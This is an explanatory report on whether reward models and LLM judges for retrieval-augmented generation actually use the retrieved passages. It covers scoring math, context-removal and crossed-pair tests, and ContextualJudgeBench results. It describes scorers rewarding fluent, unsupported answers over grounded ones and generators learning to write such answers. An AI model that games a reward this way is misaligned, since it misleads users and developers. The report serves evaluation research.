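# Do reward models for retrieval-augmented generation use the retrieved context?

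## Reward models, judges and retrieved context

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. Developers often have a second model, a reward model or judge, score the answer. That score might depend on the documents, or it might depend mostly on how good the answer looks on its own. An answer can look excellent even when nothing in the documents supports it.

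Suppose a visitor types a question into a town museum's website: "How late is the museum open on Thursdays?" The search component returns one passage: "The museum opens at 10 a.m. every day except Monday. It closes at 5 p.m., and at 8 p.m. on Thursdays." A language model might then produce any of these responses:

- "Until 8 p.m."
- "On Thursdays the museum stays open until 9 p.m. Many visitors find this the best time to come, since the galleries are quiet and the café serves a light supper."
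- "The passage does not give the Thursday closing time."

The passage is the context. The first response is grounded, or faithful, which means that the context supports all its factual statements, whether or not the context is true. The second is fluent but unsupported, because the passage gives a different closing time and doesn't mention quiet galleries or supper. The third is a refusal, which declines to answer on the grounds that the context doesn't contain the answer. The refusal is a mistake here, but it would be right if the search had returned only the passage's first sentence.

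Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their retriever turned the question and every chunk into vectors and picked the five or ten chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. A second model, the generator, took the question joined to each retrieved chunk as input, and the system combined the resulting probabilities across chunks. Knowledge was therefore stored in both the generator's parameters and the documents, so replacing the documents updated the system without retraining.

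The generator can still answer from what it learned in training, without using the context. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage, and it is for trivia, but relying on training knowledge for a small museum's opening hours can produce a wrong answer such as "9 p.m." *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler design, in which developers put the retrieved documents into the prompt of a general-purpose model without changing its parameters. The paper notes that such models often give unfaithful answers or are distracted by irrelevant documents, so something has to check the output.

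### What the score is for

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's preferences. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the generator's responses in place of people, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring responses more likely.

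The same score also has uses outside training. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N responses to one question and the system shows the user the one that scores highest. Developers also use judges to evaluate whole systems. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has changed the retriever or the generator and wants to know whether the new version answers better than the old one.

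A scorer that favours the café answer does different harm in each of these roles. In evaluation, it leads the developer to keep the worse system. In best-of-N sampling, the visitor gets the wrong closing time whenever one of the samples is a café answer, which becomes more likely as N grows. Training is the worst case, because the generator learns to write such answers.

### Three kinds of scorer

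A scalar reward model, also called a discriminative reward model, takes in the context, the question and a single response, and outputs one number. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each token. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and adds one layer that converts the hidden state at the end of the response into the score.

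The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same question and context, one labelled better. The usual training method rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, that fraction becomes σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows. Fitting the scores to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood then means making this quantity, the Bradley-Terry loss, as small as possible on average:

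−log σ(r(c,q,y⁺) − r(c,q,y⁻))

Here c is the context, q the question, y⁺ the response labelled better and y⁻ the one labelled worse. The reward model gives response y the score r(c,q,y). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. If "Until 8 p.m." and the café answer get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the grounded answer leads by 2, the model gives the labelled preference a probability of 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

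Only the difference between scores enters the loss, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating such a score as the probability that an answer is correct. If a score is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on c and q and another that depends only on q and y, replacing the museum's passage changes both responses' scores by the same amount, so their difference and order stay the same. A score that changes with the passage therefore doesn't prove that the passage affects which answer wins.

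A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that reads instructions, the question, the context and usually both responses at once, then writes text ending in a verdict. The version in *HelpSteer3-Preference* writes a critique and then a score. An ordinary language model can act as a judge with only a prompt, which then partly determines what gets rewarded. The textbook reprints an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The template has slots for a question and two answers but none for a retrieved passage. A developer can paste the passage in with the question, but the listed criteria still don't include whether the passage supports the answer. Accuracy is the closest, but it would naturally be read as whether the answer is true.

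A likelihood-based reward model gives no verdict at all. It takes in the context, the question and one response, and its output is the probability that the model itself would have written that response. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, give the usual formula:

s(c,q,y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | c, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the response's tokens, and p is the probability of token yₜ given everything before it. The context can affect the score through these probabilities. If the input contains "8 p.m. on Thursdays", for example, "8" should be more probable than "9". Length also affects the score, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and each extra token therefore tends to lower the sum. A six-token answer averaging −0.5 per token scores −3, while a forty-token answer averaging −0.3 scores −12, even though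 its typical token is more probable. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order. For this reason, Franzone and colleagues use the plain sum on one benchmark and the average on another.

Papers call these scorers implicit. The name goes back to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The paper shows that the trained model π defines a reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where x is the whole prompt (context and question), y is the response, π_ref is the model before this training, and β is a positive constant. The reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. As *RMGAP* (2026) sets out, the scorer adds up the differences in log-probability between the two models token by token, which requires keeping both. Because of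 the subtraction, a response scores higher for having become more probable in training, not merely for using common phrasing.

### Support, truth, relevance and polish

A judge that picks the better of two responses may be rewarding support in the context, truth in the world, relevance to the question, or general quality such as fluency, detail and length. These often coincide. To distinguish them, suppose that the museum moved its Thursday closing time to 9 p.m. last month, that nobody updated the web page, and that there is one more response, copied from the passage.

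| Response | Supported by the passage? | True in the world? | Answers the question? | Detail and polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until 8 p.m." | Yes | No | Yes | Little |
| "…until 9 p.m. … a light supper." | No | The time is; the rest is unknown | Yes | Much |
| "The museum opens at 10 a.m. every day except Monday." | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
| "The passage does not give the Thursday closing time." | No | No | No | Little |

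Which response should win is partly a policy choice, and benchmark builders have chosen differently. Xu and colleagues treat the context as the standard of knowledge, so "Until 8 p.m." beats the café answer even though the page is out of date. Franzone and colleagues label support and correctness separately, because a response can follow the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. Jin and colleagues include cases in which the retrieved documents conflict, some of them false ones they generated with GPT-4o, and the better response in these cases gives the true fact. A scorer with good knowledge of its own could judge such a pair correctly without using the documents.

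There is a decent argument for Xu and colleagues' stricter rule. The museum can find and correct a wrong web page, but it has no practical way to inspect what a language model has memorized. The visitor, however, wants the correct closing time and does not care where it came from.

Whichever policy one prefers, support is the only one of these qualities that requires the passage to assess. A scorer can check relevance against the question, estimate truth from its own knowledge, and judge fluency and length from the response. Whether a refusal is right also depends on the passage, since the same refusal can be correct for one passage and wrong for another.

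### Consistent accuracy and its chance levels

Researchers usually test a scorer by counting how often it picks the response labelled better, y⁺. A scalar model scores each response separately, and the pair counts as correct if y⁺ gets the higher score. A generative judge usually gets both responses in one prompt, and their order influences its verdict. Xu and colleagues therefore run every pair twice, with the order swapped, and count it as correct only if the judge picks y⁺ both times. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test.

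A generative judge that guesses at random scores 25%, because it must guess correctly in both orders of the two responses (½ × ½). A scalar model that guesses at random scores 50%, because swapping the order doesn't change its choice. A score of 50% is therefore twice the chance level for a judge but no better than chance for a scalar model. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) reports the two kinds of model against these separate baselines.

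The nominal chance level of 25% assumes that the judge's two verdicts on each pair are independent. A judge that always picks the first response scores 0%, while one that always picks the longer response scores 50% on a set where length is unrelated to the label, because its choice doesn't change with the order. Consistent accuracy also can't be inferred from accuracy in a single order, since a judge that is right on 70% of pairs in each order can have a consistent accuracy anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many pairs it gets wrong in both orders.

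### What general preference data contain

The context c appears in the Bradley-Terry loss, but the formula doesn't force the model to use it. If the better response in each training pair is recognisable from the question and the responses alone, the model can reach a low loss without using c. Most general-purpose preference data contains no retrieved context. Each example in *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used test of reward models, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the examples cover chat, reasoning and safety. Jin and colleagues put its average prompt length at 47, which is too short to include a set of retrieved documents. A typical training mixture, in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), combined three general preference collections with a set of summarization pairs. Summaries come with a source text, so some reward models have been trained on documents, but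 not on documents that were retrieved by a search engine and may not contain the answer.

Coman and colleagues say the lack of public preference data for RAG is a main obstacle to building better scorers, and Xu and colleagues describe judging against a context as "largely unseen in judge training". Both groups have since released preference pairs that include the context, as have Jin and colleagues.

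Human labels may not reward support from sources even when the sources are present. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes between answers from search-equipped models and found that citations supporting a claim raised an answer's appeal (coefficient 0.29) only slightly more than irrelevant citations did (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) is somewhat more favourable to human judges. In its data, they preferred fewer but more varied citations and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, a fault readers can spot without opening a source. The estimated effect of response length on the win rate was 21.4%.

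Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *LongRM* that existing reward models score responses mainly on attributes such as helpfulness and safety, and neglect consistency with the context. They tested four generative judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was nearly perfect on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the chance level in that test. Judges given long inputs often failed to produce a verdict in the required format, which may explain part of the decline. The good results on short contexts do not necessarily show that the judges used the document, because a judge can pick the better response without it whenever the worse response also looks worse.

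## How to test whether a score depends on the context

Accuracy on ordinary pairs can't show whether a judge checked the responses against the passage or just picked the one that looked better.

### What cancels in a comparison

Split the score that response y receives, given context c and question q, into parts:

r(c,q,y) = a(c,q) + b(y) + m(c,q,y)

The term a depends only on the context and the question, b only on the response, and m on how the response fits the context and the question. In the museum example, a might be higher for a clear passage than for a garbled one. The café answer might have a high b because it is long and detailed, and "Until 8 p.m." might have a high m because it agrees with the passage.

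Now subtract the scores of two responses to the same question and context:

r(c,q,y₁) − r(c,q,y₂) = [b(y₁) − b(y₂)] + [m(c,q,y₁) − m(c,q,y₂)]

The term a is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and b doesn't contain c. The context can therefore affect the ranking only through m. More generally, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that adding any function of the prompt to a reward model's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy or the best-of-N choice. The term a matters only when someone compares responses to different prompts, for example to keep the top-scoring 30% of a large pool as training data.

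An effect through m may be too small to change a ranking. Suppose b is 0.5 for the grounded answer, "Until 8 p.m.", and 2.0 for the café answer. If the passage gives the grounded answer an advantage of 1.0 in m, the café answer still scores 0.5 higher. The grounded answer needs an advantage of more than 1.5 in m to overcome the difference in b.

The term m also contains relevance to the question, which a scorer can assess without any passage, so a non-zero m doesn't by itself prove that the scorer uses the context. The split between b and m also isn't unique, because one can move part of b into m without changing any score. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, choose one split by convention. For each pair of responses, they look for a constant to subtract from the score gap so that the model's probability of preferring each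 response averages one half across prompts. They call this constant the prompt-free part of the gap and the remainder the prompt-related part. Their prompt is the whole input, so in RAG the prompt-related part would combine the effects of the question and the passage.

A generative judge that compares both responses at once doesn't score them separately. Its preference still divides in a similar way, into a part that is the same under any context and a part that changes with the context.

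### Why training may leave m small

The Bradley-Terry loss falls equally whether the gap between the two scores comes from b or m. The more pairs b already ranks correctly, the less incentive remains to learn m.

Suppose the better response is also the better written one in a share p of the training pairs, and the model has so far learned only to prefer good writing. Its loss is lowest when it scores the better written response log(p/(1 − p)) higher, which is 1.39 for p = 0.8. How strongly training then pushes the model to start using the context is the rate at which the loss falls as m begins to favour the supported response, which is 2p(1 − p) per pair. This rate is 0.5 for a model that has learned nothing, 0.32 at p = 0.8, 0.095 at p = 0.95, and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. By this calculation, training still pushes the model a fair amount towards using the passage when good writing and support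 coincide in 80% of pairs.

In practice the incentive can be much weaker, because b can also fit the pairs where the worse-written response wins. Mao and colleagues point out that nearly all the responses in a preference dataset are different from one another. A model can therefore learn to widen the gap in every pair while ignoring the prompt. Once b alone gives the right response a lead of 3, the incentive on that pair is 0.05, a tenth of what it was at the start.

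Reading a passage is also harder to learn than counting words. Mao and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a dataset they built so that the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. In those pairs, the prompt-free part of the gap grew much faster than the prompt-related part. In the other 20%, the prompt-free part moved in the wrong direction, so the model had learned length first and hadn't memorised the exceptions. Giving priority to pairs with a small prompt-free gap raised the model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%.

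More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider the extreme case in which a surface feature such as length is perfectly correlated with how well a response fits its prompt. Ordinary training can then produce a model that rewards length instead of fit, because both predict the labels equally well. They therefore add responses borrowed from other prompts. A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed ones tie, so surface features no longer predict the winner. This raised the RewardBench accuracy of a model built on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2%. The method should help less in RAG, because a model can reject most borrowed responses as irrelevant to the question without reading the passage.

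### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs in which the passage always supports the response labelled better, and that response is also the better written one in 80 pairs. A scorer that always picks the better written response would reach 80% accuracy without using the passage.

The next step is to cross the pairs by adding, for each one, a second passage that makes the other response right. For example, "Until 8 p.m." and "Until 9 p.m." might appear once with a passage that gives 8 p.m. and once with a passage that gives 9 p.m. The context-blind scorer picks the same response both times, so it is right once and wrong once in every pair. Its accuracy is therefore exactly 50%, no matter how well it judges writing quality.

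A scorer that uses the context correctly in 40% of cases and ignores it in the rest gets 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70% on the crossed pairs. On the original pairs it gets 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88%. The table assumes that every scorer judges answers by how well they are written when it has no passage.

| Scorer | Original pairs | Original pairs, context removed | Crossed pairs | Right under both passages |
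|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses the context in 40% of cases | 88% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Always uses the context | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

On the original pairs, removing the passage lowers even a perfect scorer's accuracy by only 20 points. On crossed pairs, an accuracy of A means that the scorer uses the context in a share 2A − 1 of cases, if it is always right when it does so. A generative judge that ignores the context can reach a consistent accuracy of at most 50% on these pairs, and it scores lower if its verdicts change with the order of the responses.

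### Removing the context

The simplest test is to score the same pairs with and without the passages and compare the accuracies. It needs no new data, and a drop in accuracy without the passages suggests that they were helping. Researchers have run this test on RAG-RewardBench, among other benchmarks.

A reward model that uses context may still show only a small drop without it if the benchmark doesn't require the context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested nine models with and without a context. Their contexts describe what the user wants and don't come from a search engine, but the same reasoning applies. Without the context, the reward model UltraRM fell from 87.6% to 52.3% on crossed pairs, but only from 91.0% to 88.8% on another test, Preference Bench. None of the nine models gained more than 2.2 points from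 the context on Preference Bench, because its better responses are recognisable without it.

A large drop in accuracy can mislead too, because the shortened input may be unlike the training data. For example, the prompt may still say to judge "using the passages below" when no passages follow. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a similar warning about their own experiments, which replaced the prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." One check is to remove the passages from pairs whose better response is obvious without them. If accuracy falls there as well, some of the original drop is probably due to the unfamiliar input.

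The drop is easier to interpret when the labels record whether each claim is supported. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested judges with and without the source, keeping the rest of the prompt identical. On claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

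In one of their examples, the question was how much it costs on average to build another storey onto a home, and a RAG system replied that its three passages didn't have enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

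Deleting only the passage annotators marked as evidence is a weaker test, because the scorer may have relied on a different passage or on none. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) therefore deletes the evidence the model itself selected. If the verdict doesn't change, the model probably relied on its own knowledge.

Removing the context can raise a score. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions and added a condition with no passages. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages and 0.978 without them. The metric counted an answer as faithful if it didn't contradict the context, and no answer can contradict an empty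 context. The same judge scored relevance to the question separately, and that score fell from between 0.658 and 0.701 with passages to 0.287 without them.

Bal and Puhan correctly call the 0.978 an artefact. It comes largely from a change in *a*, since almost any answer would score well against an empty context. Raw scores from different contexts include that change, but comparing two answers under the same context cancels it. The score against an empty context also depends on how faithfulness is defined. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes RAGAS, another evaluation toolkit, as scoring faithfulness by the share of a response's statements that the context supports. Under that definition, any answer that asserts something would score zero against an empty context.

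### Substituting an unrelated context

Replacing the passage with one from another question keeps the input in its usual format, which largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. If the ranking changes, the scorer is responding to the passage's content or to some other property of it, such as length. To control for length, the substitute should be about as long as the original.

However, an unrelated passage usually supports neither response. If the museum's passage is replaced by one about parking, both "Until 8 p.m." and "Until 9 p.m." become unsupported, and the right response is now the refusal. A scorer that behaves sensibly will then have lower accuracy when measured against the original labels. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the true source, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The document clearly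 influenced the judge, but it is less clear that the extra complaints were mistakes, since a wrong document may well fail to support a correct answer.

A ranking that stays the same when the context changes is just as ambiguous. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen judges to label user requests safe or unsafe, giving them either a relevant explanation of the terms in the request or an explanation taken from another request. The mismatched explanations caused no notable loss of accuracy. They count this as a strength, because a good safety judge should ignore irrelevant notes. For a judge of support in RAG, the same result could mean that it never checks the passage.

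Substitute passages that resemble the original are more informative than random ones. For example, a passage about the same museum with a different closing time keeps the topic and format and changes only the fact at issue. Using such a passage makes the test a crossed pair.

### Crossed pairs

Crossed pairs come closest to isolating the context's effect on the ranking, because b gives no advantage on them. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which each context is paired with another that reverses the preference. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The preferred essay covers vitamins and history when the context is a nutrition class, and sales when it is a business competition. Without the context, all nine models scored between 49% and 53%. With a one-sentence criterion as context, they scored between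 68% and 98.5%, and the highest score came from a model the team had trained on such pairs.

A score well above 50% shows that the context is changing the ranking in the right direction, but not that the scorer can judge whether the passage supports the response. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are rather easy once the context is present. A scorer that only counted the words shared by the passage and the response would get the 8 p.m. and 9 p.m. pair right. Harder crossed pairs would use paraphrases, or put both times in both passages and swap only the days they apply to.

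A scorer can also succeed on crossed pairs but fail when b is strongly against the context. Pitis and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, and added an instruction to give bad responses the higher ratings. A scorer that followed the instruction would disagree with most of the votes. UltraRM, which had scored 87.6% on crossed pairs, still agreed with 71.9% of the votes, compared with 77.1% with no added context.

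A result near 50% is ambiguous, because a context-blind scorer and one that guesses at random have the same average. They differ in the share of pairs they get right under both passages, which is 0% for a blind scalar model and 25% for a model that guesses independently each time.

Crossed pairs can also serve as training data, since b cannot fit two opposite labels on the same two responses. Krishna (2023), in *Prompt Generate Train (PGT)*, proposed this for RAG. A language model writes a question q and an answer y from a passage c. The retriever then finds other text on the question, without the chunks that produced the answer, to make a second passage c′. A language model writes a response y′ that explains why c′ can't answer the question. Combining both passages with both responses gives four cases:

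- Matched: (c, q, y) and (c′, q, y′)
- Mismatched: (c′, q, y) and (c, q, y′)

Two of the orderings printed in the paper contradict each other, but the intention seems to be that the reward model should score matched cases above mismatched ones. The answer should score higher than the refusal under c, and lower than the refusal under c′, so no setting of b can satisfy both. Some of Krishna's comparisons instead score the same response under both passages, so b cancels but a doesn't. A model could satisfy these comparisons without checking the response, by giving higher scores to passages that contain an answer.

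The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. In its design, the reversed case always involves a refusal, so a reward model trained this way could learn when a refusal is right and still fail to detect that an answer has "9 p.m." where the passage has "8 p.m."

Mao and colleagues did train on reversed pairs and found a related weakness. They copied pairs from a general preference set, reversed the labels, and added an instruction that justified the reversal by asking for the shortest or longest possible response. After ordinary training on the original and reversed pairs together, average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. Length determined the preferred response in every reversed pair, and the model learned to judge by length more readily than it learned the original preferences.

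### Training without the context

Another approach is to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with the passages and one without, and compare them on held-out pairs. For *RAGferee*, Coman and colleagues trained scalar models both ways. The model trained without passages is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on, so its accuracy is a fair estimate of what is achievable from the question and responses alone. In the worked example, it would reach about 80%, and only the remaining 20 points could show any use of the context.

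If the model with passages does better than the one without, the passages contain information about the labels and the model learned to use some of it. If the two do equally well, either the labels don't require the passages or the model failed to learn from them. Crossed pairs can distinguish these explanations, because their labels do require the passages. Either result applies to the dataset and training method tested, and reveals little about a reward model that someone else trained on other data.

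Small differences between two trained models may also be noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings, two versions ranked 15% to 19% of response pairs differently. Comparing a model trained with passages to one trained without them therefore requires several training runs of each.

### Counting verdicts that flip

All the tests so far rely on labels. Counting how often the verdict changes when the context does requires none:

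flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[v(xᵢ, cᵢ) ≠ v(xᵢ, ∅)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N items (a question with its two responses), v is the scorer's verdict, cᵢ is the context and ∅ means no context. The bracket is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. Alloula and colleagues use this formula for their safety judges. It also works with a substituted passage in place of ∅.

A flip can make a correct verdict wrong. If 10 verdicts out of 100 change from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the flip rate is 20% but accuracy is unchanged, so Alloula and colleagues report accuracy measures alongside flips. They also found that the judges that flipped most with relevant explanations tended to be the ones that flipped most with irrelevant ones, so a high flip rate can be a sign of an unstable judge. Running the judge twice on identical input gives a baseline, because a judge that samples its text will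 sometimes give different verdicts on the same input.

A low flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts should change. On one dataset, judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of requests after receiving an explanation, but many of those verdicts may have been right already. Changing the safety policy that the judges had to apply gave clearer evidence. The new policies should have reversed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges reversed about 5% on average.

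The flip rate also leaves out score changes that don't reverse the order. In the museum example, an advantage of 1.0 in m cut the café answer's lead from 1.5 to 0.5, which does not count as a flip. *DynaCF* (2026) measures both flips and changes in the gap between the two scores, but for edits to the response, such as changes in formatting or length. For a scalar model, both are just as easy to compute when the passage changes.

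On crossed pairs, every verdict should flip when the passage changes. If a scorer gets a share R of the pairs right under both passages and a share W wrong under both, its flip rate is R + W and its accuracy is (1 + R − W)/2. The scorer that uses the context in 40% of cases has R = 0.4 and W = 0, which gives the 70% accuracy given earlier. A scorer with R = 0.6 and W = 0.2 is also 70% accurate, but it flips twice as often, and a quarter of its flips are in the wrong direction.

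## ContextualJudgeBench: generative judges on pairs decided by the context

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce built ContextualJudgeBench to test generative judges on responses written from a context, in both RAG and summarization. They first released it in March 2025, so the original results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Each of the 2,000 items contains a question or instruction, a context and two responses, and the judge has to pick the better response. Each pair comes with only one context, so the pairs aren't crossed, but two of the benchmark's eight splits together approximate a crossed-pair test.

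### Four criteria in a fixed order

The benchmark ranks four criteria, and each one counts only if the responses tie on those above it:

1. Refusal: a refusal wins if the context lacks the answer and loses if the context contains it.
2. Faithfulness: the response whose facts the context supports better wins.
3. Completeness: the response that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. Conciseness: the response with less unnecessary material wins.

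Refusal has one split of answerable questions and one of unanswerable questions. Each of the other criteria has one split for question answering and one for summarization. Each split contains about 250 pairs.

To defend this order, Xu and colleagues looked at 411 pairs of summaries that people had already rated. The overall winner was at least as factual as the loser in 94% of pairs. But factuality was rated yes or no, and 301 pairs tied on it, so the more factual summary must have won roughly three quarters of the remaining 110. People evidently cared about factuality but didn't always put it first, so a judge that imitated them perfectly would lose points on this benchmark.

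ContextualJudgeBench takes some pairs from existing human annotations, in which people had rated several responses to the same context, and selects two responses that differed clearly on one criterion. For the other pairs, a language model wrote at least one of the responses following instructions. It wrote refusals that named specific missing information, made up answers to unanswerable questions, left out key facts while elaborating on minor ones, and inserted needless quotations.

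The prompt for unfaithful answers was written to produce responses that could be correct answers to the question but were unfaithful to the context, which makes it harder for a judge to reject them simply because they are false. In one pair from this split, the question is whether Star Wars was a book or a movie first. The passage describes the novelization of the 1977 film and gives its publication date as November 1976. The preferred response is that the book came first, and the rejected one is "Movie first." A judge that relied on the usual meaning of "novelization" would choose the rejected response.

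Other pairs depend less on the context. In one, the question is the legal age to own a pistol in Michigan. One response gives 18 when buying from a private seller and 21 from a licensed dealer, while the other gives only 18. A judge could guess which is more complete without reading the passage.

### The NBA draft pair

One question in the faithfulness split is, "Who has the number one pick in the NBA draft this year?" The context covers the 2015 draft, in which the Minnesota Timberwolves won the lottery for the first pick and Karl-Anthony Towns became the first Dominican chosen first overall. Response A names the Timberwolves and Towns. Response B also names the Timberwolves, but it repeats a point about their history and adds that the Los Angeles Lakers received the second pick in 2015, "giving them the number one pick in the 2018 NBA draft."

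Neither response refuses, so the comparison moves on to faithfulness. Xu and colleagues mark the claim about the Lakers as unverifiable from the context, so response A wins before completeness and conciseness are considered.

A judge could also correctly pick response A without the context, either by penalizing response B's repetition or by recognizing that its last claim is false, since the Phoenix Suns had the first pick in 2018.

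### Results by split

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models trained as judges and nine general-purpose models. The prompt included the context and explained the order of the criteria. Skywork-8B, built from Llama-3.1-8B, gives a verdict with no explanation. SFRJudge-70B is Salesforce's own judge, built from Llama-3.1-70B. o1 is an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The table gives consistent accuracy in percent.

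| Split | Skywork-8B | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o | o1 | MiniCheck | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 60.8 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 | 62.4 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 12.0 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 60.0 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 38.8 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 31.6 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 59.2 | 70.4 | 54.4 |
| Completeness, questions | 38.4 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 48.4 | – | 22.4 |
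| Completeness, summaries | 26.7 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 63.7 | – | 23.1 |
| Conciseness, questions | 29.4 | 44.7 | 12.9 | 15.3 | – | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 21.3 | 36.1 | 22.5 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Average | 32.4 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 55.3 | – | – |

The best overall score was o1's 55.3%, and the best among the trained judges was SFRJudge-70B's 51.4%. Two other reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 52.6% and 51.9%. Scores varied widely between splits, though. On faithfulness in question answering, the split closest to the museum example, o1 was right in both orders on 84.4% of pairs, while Skywork-8B was right on 38.8%.

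MiniCheck and RAGAS are specialised checkers. MiniCheck is a classifier that estimates the probability that a document supports a text, and the response with the higher probability is preferred. RAGAS scores each response separately on several measures, using prompted language models and text embeddings. MiniCheck, which has 7 billion parameters, nearly matched o1 on faithfulness in question answering and beat it by 11 points on summaries.

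That comparison favors MiniCheck, which scores responses one at a time and so has a chance level of 50%, while the judges' chance level is 25%. Xu and colleagues also give o1's accuracy with the responses in a single order, the one in which it did better overall. On that measure, o1 scored 90.0% on faithfulness in question answering and 66.8% in summaries, compared with MiniCheck's 83.2% and 70.4%. SFRJudge-70B, measured the same way, scored 75.6% and 65.2%. MiniCheck, a small model trained only to check support, was thus about as good at judging faithfulness as o1, the best general model of early 2025, and better than SFRJudge-70B, which is ten times its size.

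Judges have improved since then, but published scores on ContextualJudgeBench have not kept up. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer family of Salesforce judges and compared them with GPT-5 on five sets of pairs, but not on ContextualJudgeBench. On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness without retrieved passages, GPT-5 had a consistent accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 21.1% for Atla-Selene-8B, one of the judges in the original ContextualJudgeBench study. Franzone and colleagues ran part of ContextualJudgeBench in 2026, but they used likelihood-based and specialist reward models, most of which scored only slightly above chance before further training.

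### Adding the two refusal scores

The refusal splits allow a rough test of whether a judge uses the context. Suppose that a judge never uses it and that the two splits contain similar pairs. The judge picks the answer in both orders on a share *a* of the pairs, picks the refusal in both orders on a share *b*, and changes its choice with the order on the rest. Its consistent accuracy is then *a* on answerable questions and *b* on unanswerable ones, and the two can't add up to more than 100%. Random guessing gives a sum of 50%, and a perfect judge gets 200%.

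Xu and colleagues report the two scores separately, so the sums below were calculated from their figures for this report. The last column uses a second set of results, in which the prompt named only the criterion for that split.

| Judge | All criteria in the prompt | Only refusal validity named |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 60.8 + 12.0 = 72.8 | 50.4 + 16.8 = 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 + 43.2 = 71.2 | 0.0 + 93.6 = 93.6 |
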